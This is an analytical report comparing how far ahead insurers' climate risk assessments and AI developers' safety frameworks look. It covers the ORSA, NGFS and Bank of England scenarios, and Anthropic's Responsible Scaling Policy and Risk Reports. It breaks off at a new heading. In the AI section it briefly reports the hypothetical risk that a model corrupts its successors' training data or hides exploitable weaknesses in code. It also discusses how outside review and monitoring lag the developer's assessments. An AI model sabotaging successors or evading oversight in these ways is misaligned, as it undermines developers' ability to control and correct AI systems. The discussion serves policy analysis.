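The insurer's freedom to adjust is a risk for policyholders. Suppose a family buys a house in the town in year 10 with a 30-year mortgage, and the premium exactly covers the expected loss. On the faster path, the family pays €400 in the first year and about €985 in year 23. Then the reinsurers leave. If the insurer also leaves, the family has no cover, a house worth much less and 17 years of mortgage payments to go. The family could bear higher premiums more easily than the loss of cover, and its one-year policies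 gave it no reason to expect either.

When all the insurers leave the town, the household, its bank or the government has to bear the possible losses. An insurer could reply that this is a matter for public policy. The ORSA covers the insurer's own risks, and an insurer that has left a town in good time has managed them well. AMICE took a similar view of long-range analysis. It thought that scenarios spanning decades may be useful for society as a whole, but it did not consider quantitative ones sensible for a single insurer. It thought dedicated experts should carry out climate research centrally.

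EIOPA said insurers face a "strategic challenge and opportunity" to make insurance more affordable and more widely available, and to help reduce climate change and adapt to it. These aims go beyond checking an insurer's solvency, and AMICE had reason to ask how far the ORSA should serve them. In the coastal town, however, they are hard to separate from solvency. If the insurer sees the danger early and warns the town, the town can build a wall, and the insurer keeps its customers and the value of its loans. With a five-year horizon, the insurer would see the danger too late for that.

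### Bringing distant losses into a five-year plan

An assessment can keep the short horizon and still cover some distant risks. EIOPA's *Resolutions to Consultation Opinion Sustainable Finance Solvency II* (2019) records one respondent's view that a longer horizon for capital requirements would be too onerous and disruptive. The respondent proposed keeping the current horizon and adjusting the parameters that affect long-term cash flows, and therefore the values of assets and liabilities.

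A five-year scenario can include losses from distant events by assuming that investors recognise the danger early, because the value of a long-lived asset can change well before the events it depends on. A 25-year bond with a face value of €100 that pays €4 a year is worth €100 when investors require a 4% return. If investors decide after two years that the borrower faces a difficult transition and require 5% instead, the bond falls to about €86.50, although the borrower may not miss a payment for another 15 years, if ever. An otherwise identical three-year bond would fall by only about €1. An insurer can also assume that a government suddenly introduces a high carbon tax, or that several natural disasters come close together.

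On 7 May 2025, the NGFS published short-term scenarios that run to 2030. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short-term scenarios for central banks supervisors* explains that they followed feedback from financial firms on the long-term scenarios, and that the NGFS wanted results that fitted the current business, credit and electoral cycles. These cycles are close to the horizons that Carney had blamed for the tragedy ten years earlier. The NGFS placed the shocks within those horizons rather than trying to persuade firms to look past them.

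The four NGFS scenarios combine climate policy and extreme weather in different ways. They start from the International Monetary Fund's economic projections of October 2023. The NGFS modelled disasters that strike together, grouping floods with storms, and heatwaves with droughts and wildfires. It also modelled how a shock in one region spreads to others through trade and finance, and how the damage affects inflation. The results cover individual sectors as well as whole economies.

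A sequence of extreme but plausible weather events causes losses that peak at 12.5% of GDP in Africa, and also affects the rest of the world. A delayed and abrupt transition reduces global output by 1.3% each year and raises unemployment by 1.3 percentage points. Electricity suppliers, which need a lot of capital and carry a lot of debt, become more than 10 percentage points more likely to default, from a low starting point. Carbon Tracker thought such results might change investors' behaviour more than estimates of global GDP would, because investors own stocks and bonds. An insurer can also use them more directly. If it holds €50 million of electricity suppliers' bonds and would recover half its money after a default, an extra 10 points of default probability adds about €2.5 million to its expected loss.

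The NGFS did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. An insurer can use them to work out what a sudden transition would cost it, but not how much to spend on avoiding that cost. The NGFS suggested that users who want probabilities ask experts or infer expectations of default from markets. EIOPA's long-term scenarios have no probabilities either. A shorter horizon makes it easier to describe the economy in detail, but an insurer still doesn't know whether a government will introduce a carbon tax in 2028.

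The short-term scenarios also leave out climate tipping points, the one case in which AMICE doubted that insurers could adapt in time. Carbon Tracker criticised this omission, which the long-term scenarios share. It also thought that the NGFS had underestimated the risk that governments would default, especially those that depend on selling oil and gas at high prices.

A more basic limitation is that the scenarios cover only five years. According to the NGFS documentation, the transition has little or no effect on physical risk in that time, because today's weather reflects past emissions. Carbon Tracker objected that cuts in methane act faster than cuts in carbon dioxide and deserve separate treatment, but most of the benefit of lower emissions still falls outside the period. The scenarios therefore include the cost of an abrupt transition but almost none of the damage it would prevent.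 An insurer that used them to compare climate policies would conclude that the cheapest course was usually to do very little, which is an example of the tragedy of the horizon. The NGFS designed the scenarios for stress testing, not as forecasts.

A short scenario also tests only the commitments an insurer has now or will make within a few years. Suppose the insurer in the coastal town starts lending €10 million a year today, and borrowers repay each loan in equal yearly parts over 30 years. If it assumes that reinsurers leave at the end of year 3, it will find about €28 million of loans at risk. If they leave at the end of year 23 and it has kept lending until then, it will have about €138 million at risk. The insurer could repeat the exercise every year and see the figure grow. A board that set a limit of, say, €50 million would then stop lending in time without looking beyond five years.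 But to choose a sensible limit, the board needs some idea of how likely the reinsurers are to leave before the loans end, which means looking decades ahead.

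## Whether a longer horizon changes what firms do

Even if an insurer can assess its risks decades ahead, its board may carry on as before. The effect of a longer assessment depends largely on why firms neglect distant losses. Some may not see the losses because their analysis stops after a few years, while others may see them but expect someone else to pay. A longer assessment should help firms that do not see the losses, but it gives the others no new reason to act.

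In an invented example, a firm can earn €10 million now from an activity that will do €100 million of damage in year 20. If the firm discounts future money at 5% a year, the damage has a present value of about €38 million. A firm that will bear all of the damage should refuse, but if its assessment covers only five years, it will miss the damage and go ahead. A firm that will bear only a tenth of the damage expects a cost of €3.8 million in today's money, so it will go ahead however many years its assessment covers. If a firm's share of the damage is below about 27%, a longer assessment will leave it better informed but won't change its decision.

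The insurer in the coastal town will bear the losses on its 30-year mortgages itself, but when it withdraws flood cover, its customers bear much of the loss.

### What analysts see beyond year five

*All Swans Are Black in the Dark* (Naqvi, Burke and colleagues, 2017) found that analysts who value shares or rate bonds typically forecast a company's cash flows for three to five years and then extrapolate. In a few very stable sectors, the forecast reaches seven to eleven years. The researchers worked for the 2° Investing Initiative, a think tank that wants finance to serve climate goals. A companion study with the consultancy Mercer found that managers of long-term equity funds hold a share for 1.7 years on average, although the pension funds and insurers that invest for the long term should be seeking the best return over 15 to 30 years.

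Most of the value of such an investor's portfolio lies beyond the forecast, although Naqvi and colleagues give different figures for how much. They give about 80% in their summary, but two thirds in the chart beside it, which is for a portfolio of 40% shares and 60% bonds. For shares alone, they calculated more than 82%, using valuation models of 107 large US companies. The lower figure looks right for the mixed portfolio because bonds, unlike shares, mature. If 82% of the shares' value lies beyond year five, a total of two thirds implies about 56% for the bonds, which is plausible if some of them mature within five years.

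Simple arithmetic produces shares of this size. Suppose an asset pays a level amount C every year for ever, and investors discount at a rate r. It is worth C/r today. After five years the remaining payments will again be worth C/r, and the value of that sum today is (C/r) × (1+r)⁻⁵. The share of value that lies beyond year five is therefore

(1+r)⁻⁵,

which is 78% at a discount rate of 5% and 68% at 8%. If the payments grow by 2% a year, the share at 8% rises to 75%. Almost any long-lived asset would give a similar result, so the figure does not show that markets have mispriced anything. It shows how much is at stake if they have.

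An analyst who extrapolates does value year six and beyond, but assumes that nothing breaks the trend. In the valuation models for utilities, more than 65% of the value came from cash flows over 20 years away. A constant yearly payment discounted at 5% would have only 38% of its value that far out, so the models must have assumed a lower discount rate, growing payments or both. Naqvi and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a car maker that ignores self-driving technology. It earns roughly what analysts project for some years, then loses its customers to shared cars.

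Analysts said they stopped at year five because the methods were difficult, companies provided too little forward-looking data, and most companies could adapt. One former head of equity research dismissed the think tank's classification of long-term risks as too academic and said, "Tell me what the risk is and when it will happen." But most analysts agreed that a lack of demand from investors could explain the short horizon by itself.

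This last answer suggests that poor incentives are one reason analysts don't look further ahead. A manager who will sell a share in 1.7 years cares mostly about what the next buyer will pay. That price reflects a distant loss only if the next buyer looks ahead, or expects a later buyer to. The earlier owners have little reason to pay for a 20-year forecast, even though the final owner would have liked one.

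The evidence comes largely from workshops, interviews and published research notes, and no one tested whether investors who received a longer forecast would have bought or sold anything different. Some equity analysts told the think tank that their colleagues use cash-flow models mainly to justify a price they have taken from the market and from each other. If so, the length of the forecast matters less than it seems. One rating agency said that it tries to include every risk it can see, no matter when the risk might occur.

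### When others will bear the loss

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the discussion of time horizons misses the main problem. In *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), he calls a firm short-termist only if it takes a profit now that will later cost the firm itself more, after discounting. If the firm also profits in the long run while outsiders suffer the damage, economists call the damage an externality, and a patient firm will go on causing it.

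Roe's main example is DuPont, the US chemical company, which judges had praised for its long-term outlook. For six decades DuPont released a highly toxic chemical while making Teflon. It knew of the danger and refused inexpensive measures to reduce it. A shareholder who held DuPont's stock throughout made money from the pollution, even though the company was eventually caught. Roe also points to the large oil companies, which still produce oil even though their planning departments project energy needs decades ahead, far beyond the horizon of an insurer's business plan.

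Carney contrasted his tragedy of the horizon with the tragedy of the commons, but Roe treats climate change as a commons problem. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Roe also includes the cost to future generations. He calls it an externality because people not yet born take no part in today's markets.

Roe argues that the passage of time matters mainly because it helps firms avoid paying for the harm they cause. By the time a victim falls ill, the company may have closed, the cause may be hard to prove, or the deadline for suing may have passed. Even conduct that looks short-sighted afterwards may have been worth the risk to the firm. Suppose 1,000 firms each gain $1 million by harming outsiders, and one of them is caught and pays $50 million. That firm loses money overall, but the expected cost to each firm was only $50,000.

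He concludes that longer corporate horizons would do little or nothing for the climate, and could do harm if they gave politicians an excuse to avoid a carbon tax. A tax makes the polluter pay, so it works whatever the firm's horizon. In the example of €100 million of damage, a charge of €38 million today would stop even a firm that planned only to the end of the year.

Roe's argument is convincing for companies that cause climate change, but the ORSA deals mainly with harm that an insurer will suffer. By his test, the coastal insurer's long mortgages are a true horizon problem, because the insurer itself will lose more than it gains. He also accepts that executives may tolerate a hidden cost if they expect to leave before anyone discovers it. He proposes paying them in shares that they must keep for many years, which works only if the firm eventually has to pay. An ORSA with a longer horizon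 would show the board the cost but would not change how executives are paid.

Jakob Thomä, who co-founded the think tank behind the 2017 study, reached a similar conclusion about measurement. Ten years after Carney's speech, he praised its diagnosis in *Jakob Thomä on… the tragedy of the Tragedy of the Horizons speech*, but complained that the remedy hardly went beyond disclosure and stress tests. Measuring long-term risks does not make them any less long-term, he argued, and "unless incentives change, no, they won't get managed". He still believes that the financial sector is short-sighted, whereas Roe considers the evidence divided.

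Thomä would rather change what firms must do. His suggestions include mandatory insurance against climate damage, limits on share buybacks, minimum budgets for long-term investment research, and rainy-day funds for companies. A rainy-day fund would help cover losses even at a company whose managers never thought about the distant future. Insurers already have something similar in their capital requirement, although the ORSA does not determine its size. Thomä offers little evidence that disclosure has failed, and he admits that friends can tell him countless stories of companies that changed their practice because of it.

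The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, judges disclosure more harshly in *From the Tragedy of the Horizon to the Tragicomedy of Climate Disclosure*. It accepts that the reporting schemes Carney inspired produced far more and better climate information, but argues that governments then treated disclosure as a substitute for action, passing reporting laws while carbon prices stayed too low to change behaviour and fossil fuel subsidies continued. When investors began using the information to pressure heavy emitters, those companies and their allies fought back. The US securities regulator adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within a month and stopped defending it in court in early 2025. By the end of that year, EU lawmakers had agreed to cut sharply the number of companies that must report.

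It is hard to know whether disclosure displaced other policies, because carbon taxes are unpopular and governments that passed disclosure laws might have avoided them anyway. The EDHEC Climate Institute also acknowledges that Carney never expected disclosure to work without credible government policy. The institute's more modest claim, that better measurement improves management only where firms have the right incentives, is easier to defend and applies equally to the ORSA.

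### How exposed companies respond

Xia Li of London Business School and Caroline Flammer of Columbia University studied more than 2,000 listed US firms from 2002 to 2021 in *Climate Risk Exposure and Firms' Climate Strategies* (2025). They found that firms more exposed to climate risk did less to cut their emissions. Firms facing more physical risk focused on adaptation, such as stronger buildings and a wider choice of suppliers, while those facing more transition risk were more likely to lobby against climate policy.

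The authors explain their method in *How companies respond to climate risks and why it matters*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute. They measured physical risk using a commercial data provider's scores for hazards such as floods and heatwaves. For transition risk, they multiplied a firm's total emissions by the ratio of those emissions to its sector's average. They identified adaptation from companies' climate disclosures, and political activity from records of lobbying, positions on state bills and chief executives' political donations. They measured efforts to cut emissions by changes in emissions intensity and the kinds of target a firm adopted.

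These findings fit Roe's argument rather well. A firm that raises its warehouse above flood level keeps the whole benefit, but if it cuts its emissions it shares the benefit with everyone else. Even a firm with perfect foresight would therefore prefer to raise the warehouse. The lobbying makes sense too, since a carbon tax would make the firm pay for emissions whose costs now fall on outsiders.

*When climate risk rises, firms adapt and lobby instead of transform*, Li's summary for her business school, reports that firms with longer time horizons invest more in decarbonisation when they face higher climate risk, and lobby for stricter policy. This suggests that horizons do make a difference, but the finding is an association, and patient firms may differ from impatient ones in other ways. The study also judged a firm's horizon partly by how heavily executive pay depended on the share price,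 and not by how far ahead its risk assessment looked, so it is better evidence about incentives than about the ORSA. And because the measure of transition risk rises with a firm's emissions, the firms with the highest scores are heavy emitters, for whom cutting emissions may simply cost more.

A separate study by Li (2025) of listed companies around the world, *Physical climate change exposure and firms' adaptation strategy*, reports that firms adapt more often and more completely to the forecast exposures that matter most to their own business. Firms that could not see distant climate losses would not behave this way, so companies seem to look ahead reasonably well when their own property is at risk.

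### The Bank of England's 30-year exercise

In 2021 and 2022 the Bank of England came close to directly testing whether a longer horizon changes what firms do, when it asked the largest UK banks and insurers to work through 30 years of climate change. The participants included seven banks and building societies, five life insurers, several general (non-life) insurers and ten syndicates at Lloyd's. The Bank published the findings in *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022).

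The exercise had three scenarios. In the first, governments act early, and the carbon price in the UK and the EU climbs from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 by 2050. In the second, they wait ten years and then act abruptly, which causes a recession. In the third, they take no further action and warming reaches 3.3°C. The Bank deliberately made this scenario severe by bringing forward conditions that would otherwise arrive later in the century. Firms estimated their losses as if their balance sheets stayed as they were at the end of 2020, and separately described how they would respond.

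Firms responded to all three scenarios in much the same way, broadly following their existing net-zero plans and planning to reduce their exposure to similar sectors. This is odd, because the largest losses were in different sectors. In the two scenarios with climate policy, insurers lost most on shares in carbon-intensive industries such as oil and electricity supply. In the scenario without it, they lost most on forestry, fishing and food manufacturing. An insurer that sells its oil shares in all three is applying its own climate policy rather than responding to each scenario. Firms found it hard to think through their responses in depth because they had to guess what form government policy would take, which may partly explain the similarity.

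General insurers did have a specific response to the hottest scenario. They would raise premiums at the yearly renewal. They expected annual UK losses to rise by about 50% over the 30 years, and said households and businesses would ultimately bear these losses through higher premiums or less cover. About 7% of the UK households they insured could end up without insurance. Flood Re, a publicly backed pool that reinsures household flood risk, is due to close in 2039. The firms supported continuing it and extending it to homes built after 2009.

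Life insurers expected to lose about £200 billion on their investments in the same scenario, or 15% of their value. Policyholders and certain features of the balance sheet would absorb about 90% of this, leaving roughly £20 billion for shareholders. In some funds the saver bears most of the investment risk. Annuity providers benefit from a rule that lets them value their liabilities at a higher discount rate when the yields on the matching bonds rise, so part of the loss does not appear in their regulatory accounts. Customers do not bear that part, so insurers would pass on less than 90% of the loss. Even so, a life insurer that looks 30 years ahead and finds that its shareholders will bear a tenth of the loss has less reason to prevent it than one would expect from the full £200 billion.

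The exercise did reveal risks that firms had not seen. Insurers had to assess how they would fare in seven hypothetical climate lawsuits against their customers. Many had never tried to add up this exposure across their products, and several struggled to do so. The insurers found that policies covering the personal liability of company directors were the most likely to pay out. They had written about 8,500 such policies, and the cover for a large global firm typically exceeds £100 million, although several insurers share it. Firms that looked at a wider range of hazards also found that some minor ones could become important, notably wildfire in the United States.

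However, a long horizon did not guarantee a good assessment. Some firms could not adapt their models to the scenario. Bank staff used more conservative assumptions and estimated that UK insurance losses could rise by up to four times as much as firms had submitted, tripling instead of growing by half. When different firms assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious estimates of losses were on average about ten times the least cautious.

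The Bank of England concluded that the exercise had spurred firms to improve their risk management, but they still needed to do much more. Firms did change what they do by talking to large corporate customers about their climate plans and building better tools. Most of the other responses were statements about what firms would do in a hypothetical future. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements, so submitting a large loss did not force a firm to hold more capital.

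### European insurers before and after 2021

Evidence that a longer ORSA changes decisions would be an insurer refusing a loan or selling a bond because of a risk it saw beyond year five. A new scenario in the report shows only that somebody did the analysis. EIOPA surveyed insurers' use of climate scenarios once before its 2021 opinion and once after, and both surveys cover reports in much more detail than decisions.

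For the earlier survey, EIOPA asked national supervisors in thirty countries to examine the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. At most 13% referred to climate scenarios, and even that figure is too high because in many countries it included reports that only mentioned climate risk. Insurers that had not quantified the risk cited uncertainty, missing data, the number of factors involved and the short horizon of their ORSAs, usually three to five years.

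The existing analyses rarely looked far ahead. Of the ORSAs that described an analysis, 58% contained only a qualitative one. Most of the quantitative work covered one to five years or gave no period, and nearly all of it considered only existing business. One insurer raised its expected claims by 5% a year in the affected lines. Another modelled four European windstorms in a single year, with no reinsurance left for the fourth. These tests are useful, but EIOPA found many such tests hard to distinguish from the ordinary catastrophe scenarios insurers already ran. One of the few analyses with a longer horizon followed an investment portfolio from 2018 to 2033 under three levels of warming.

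Yet many of the same insurers had already made decisions about the transition, through sustainability policies that often ruled out investing in coal or insuring it. The survey recorded no explicit assessment of their exposure to transition risk, and they may have acted to protect their reputation or because they thought it right. Whatever the reason, they did not need a 30-year scenario to give up coal. A supervisor who later found both a coal policy and a long scenario at the same insurer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the scenario had led to the policy.

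EIOPA carried out its second survey in 2024 and published the findings in July 2025. According to its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change*, most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs. Many used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked their assessments to defined management actions. EIOPA also saw insurers increasingly using the results of their assessments in strategic decisions.

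This is a large change, but the two samples differ. The later one covered about 85% of the market but only 26% of insurers, so it consisted mainly of big firms, which have more staff to run scenarios. If "most" means just over half, we can be sure only that about 13% of all insurers use scenarios, which is no higher than the ceiling in the first survey. The true figure is surely higher, since some insurers outside the sample must use them too, but we learn little about small insurers from the survey. Nor can we use it to separate the effect of EIOPA's opinion from that of other changes in those five years, including better public scenarios and the prospect of a binding law.

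But the statement also reports that many insurers still found it difficult to extend their analysis beyond the usual ORSA period, because of gaps in the data, uncertain models and a poor fit with business planning. Insurers had given much the same reasons in 2019. In some parts of the market, climate risk still had limited influence on strategy and capital planning. Climate scenarios therefore spread much faster than long horizons, and an insurer could count towards the improvement even if its scenario ended within its business planning period.

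Supervisors also found that insurers in countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. Some firms may therefore avoid the long-term scenarios in Article 45a by setting a high threshold for materiality.

The link to management actions is the best sign that the assessments affect decisions, but EIOPA did not publish how many insurers had made such a link or give examples of what they planned. An action in an ORSA may be a plan for circumstances that never arise, and EIOPA did not report in the statement whether any insurer lent less, sold assets or changed its cover as a result. The surveys are therefore good evidence that large insurers changed their reports, but rather weak evidence of any change in their business.

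Article 45a could provide a better test once it applies, because it exempts small and non-complex insurers from the scenarios. Supervisors could compare insurers just above and just below the size limit in the same flood-prone region, and check whether those above it lend for shorter periods or sell more of their long bonds. If after a few years those insurers write longer ORSA reports but otherwise act the same as the exempt ones, that would support AMICE's view that the costs outweigh the benefits.

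## How far ahead AI developers' own risk assessments look

Insurers assess their own risks at least once a year and usually look three to five years ahead. AI developers assess theirs more often, but most of the rules they follow don't specify how far ahead an assessment should look. The companies mainly examine the models they already have.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its risk assessments in unusual detail. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic AI risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, and the two largest revisions changed how it looks ahead.

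### A safety margin measured in computing power

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to introduce stronger safeguards if a model reached a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. But a company that tests only for abilities its models already have may cross a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic therefore set out to evaluate its models every three months, with tests meant to give a warning while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

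This buffer is an assessment horizon in different units. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of B gives a warning of

ln B ÷ ln g years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. If two years of such progress happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold and the buffer would last 4.9 months. Under the condition H ≥ L + R, a three-month interval leaves 6.8 months to prepare safeguards in the first case and 1.9 months in the second. The growth rates are only illustrations, but they show that any buffer measured in computing power gives less warning when progress speeds up, which is when a company most needs it.

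The buffer also works only if someone can predict from today's model what a much larger one will be able to do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that, in one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk at the time, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

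Anthropic had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, and said the extra days had let its teams get better at elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. A hurried test can miss an ability that the model already has, so shortening the review interval can make each assessment less reliable.

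Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, extended the interval between comprehensive assessments. Anthropic would now carry one out after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made to a model after its main training. The new version also replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change the models' abilities, and required Anthropic to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

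European supervisors similarly let insurers update long-term climate scenarios less than once a year, but they wanted a longer horizon in return. Anthropic lengthened the interval and made the horizon vaguer. This looks like a step backwards, but it probably reduced protection less than it seems to, because a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure gives little warning.

The policy also became less specific about later stages of AI development. Williams and Freund write that the old versions specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, while the February 2026 version specifies them only for the next level. In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped a related promise to define tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and later that listing controls for future models in advance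 was too rigid. Again, less was lost than it sounds, because the company had always left the higher levels largely undefined.

### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main addition is the Risk Report, a public assessment of the risks Anthropic's models pose, which the company must publish every three to six months. In the first report, Anthropic set out to evaluate how far its AI systems "pose catastrophic risk", given what it knew about their abilities and its existing safeguards. This is an assessment of present risk, and the policy requires little beyond that.

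The introduction to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes Risk Reports as covering the safety of models "at the time of publication", but the detailed rules allow a report's coverage date to be up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic used all 30 days in its next report, which it published on 14 August and which covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the following report, the August description of its models will be about seven months old when it is replaced.

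Two kinds of extra update shorten this delay. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any covered in its earlier published analyses. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. Insurers must similarly repeat their ORSA after a significant change. For an internal model, however, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be some time after employees start using the model.

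Anthropic's Risk Reports must include the threats it considers, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the reasons the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also outline its plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks, under the heading "Looking forward". It does not have to predict what its next models will be able to do or when one might cross a capability threshold. An insurer, by contrast, has to project its capital needs over at least its planning period.

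Anthropic introduced the coverage date partly so that reports could be more thorough while "staying applicable over several months". This period is the closest thing to an assessment horizon in the policy, and it lasts until about the next report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and its chapter on misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, has a short section called "Looking forward". The contents list shows that section starting on page 74 and the next on page 75. Anthropic lists among the chapter's limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", a possibility that makes a forecast more useful but also less reliable.

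In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's report assesses only present models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. He would have liked Anthropic to estimate the risks from future models and identify what it needed to do about them, but he mostly accepts the omission because the report is already so long. He adds that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while ago.

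The report also covers ways in which current models could cause harm later. Anthropic considers whether a model might corrupt the data used to train its successors, or hide weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit. The policy's threshold for this threat concerns sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe", with no limit on how much later. A Risk Report could therefore cover a catastrophe in 2035 that a 2026 model had made more likely, but leave out one in the spring after the report caused by a model that Anthropic had not yet built. Insurers leave a similar gap when they assess only their existing business.

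The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The policy had not required it to forecast the later verdict. Each new report must review changes in the company's safeguards and decisions to use new models internally since the last report. But because Anthropic need not make forecasts, it has none to check against events. Insurers will have to do something closer to such a check under Article 45a, which requires them to consider how well their earlier scenario tools performed.

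### Where expectations enter the policy

One capability threshold, for the automation of AI research, does depend partly on expected progress. Such automation could make every other risk develop faster. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

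The policy gives no period for that expectation, and Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. It clarified the wording in April 2026 and changed it again in July. Under the July wording, cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls, do not count. Anthropic excluded them because other factors might continue to offset the tools' effect.

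Anthropic has told investors more about its expectations than the policy requires it to tell readers of its Risk Reports. A company must file an S-1, which describes its business and risks, before selling shares to the American public. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* summarises a TechCrunch article on an amended version of Anthropic's filing. Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though it had not found that any current model had reached it. It warned that using AI in research could speed up model development beyond its ability to build and test safeguards. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised such acceleration immediately. Under the 30-day rule on internal models, a company that notices a change late will also start counting the 30 days late.

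The filing shows that Anthropic has a view about models it has not yet finished. It is a weak forecast, though, because it gives no date more specific than "soon" and because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. According to the same summary, the company is considering a further update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models.

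There are reasons for leaving such views out of a safety assessment. Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, let alone when a future one will. When it introduced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In February the company said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold it then used for automated research, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

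The old policy also discouraged forecasts, because it implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The same reasoning applies to forecasts, since announcing that a model would cross a threshold in June would also have meant announcing when a pause might begin. Anthropic has dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund worry that this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but the change should at least give it less reason to avoid an honest forecast.

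### Dates for safeguards

Anthropic does set dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the other new document in the 2026 policy. The Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress and try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

One of them, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, concerned the filters that stop its models from helping to make chemical and biological weapons. The company already paid outsiders to find ways around these filters. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would do at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It had only moderate confidence in meeting the goal, because doing so required research. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' results from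 April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

Anthropic set the goal about ten and a half months before the target date and finished the work in seven and a half months. That is a rare published figure for something like a lead time at an AI developer, and it is longer than the six months that may pass between two Risk Reports. The figure is rough because the work produced a better way of testing a safeguard rather than a new safeguard, and Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it set the goal.

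Other goals are easier to meet. Anthropic had promised to launch ambitious security research projects, and by 2 April it had done so and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a project is much less work than finishing it, so the number of completed goals is a poor measure of how well protected the company is.

The policy does not require Anthropic to state when its models will make each safeguard necessary. Readers of the Roadmap can check whether the company met its own deadlines, but they need a forecast of the threat to judge whether those deadlines were early enough.

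### How long outside review takes

Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing forecasts, but so far their reviews have appeared well after the assessments. METR, which tests AI models and studies their risks, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It published its findings on 8 May (METR, 2026), more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the new policy and its first Risk Report. METR issued two versions of the review, one based on the text it first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

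The review of the August report took about as long. METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the report's coverage date. Anthropic could publish its next report as early as mid-November. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future.

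These reviews were not the policy's full process, in which Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy requires that process only when a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

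### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI was at first more explicit about forecasting. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, it planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also planned to forecast how risks would develop, to give itself time to prepare safety and security measures. In this report's terms, OpenAI recognised that its horizon had to allow for the lead time. The version it published in April 2025 ties assessments to events, above all the release of a significantly more capable model, rather than to a calendar.

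In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Its early-warning tests were meant to indicate when a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next round of testing.

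That is a modest forecast, and it deals directly with the review interval. A warning that extended only to the next round would leave no time to build anything, so Google DeepMind added that its tests should provide an adequate safety buffer. It did not specify the buffer's size, and it would have had the same difficulty as Anthropic in measuring one.

### What the law requires

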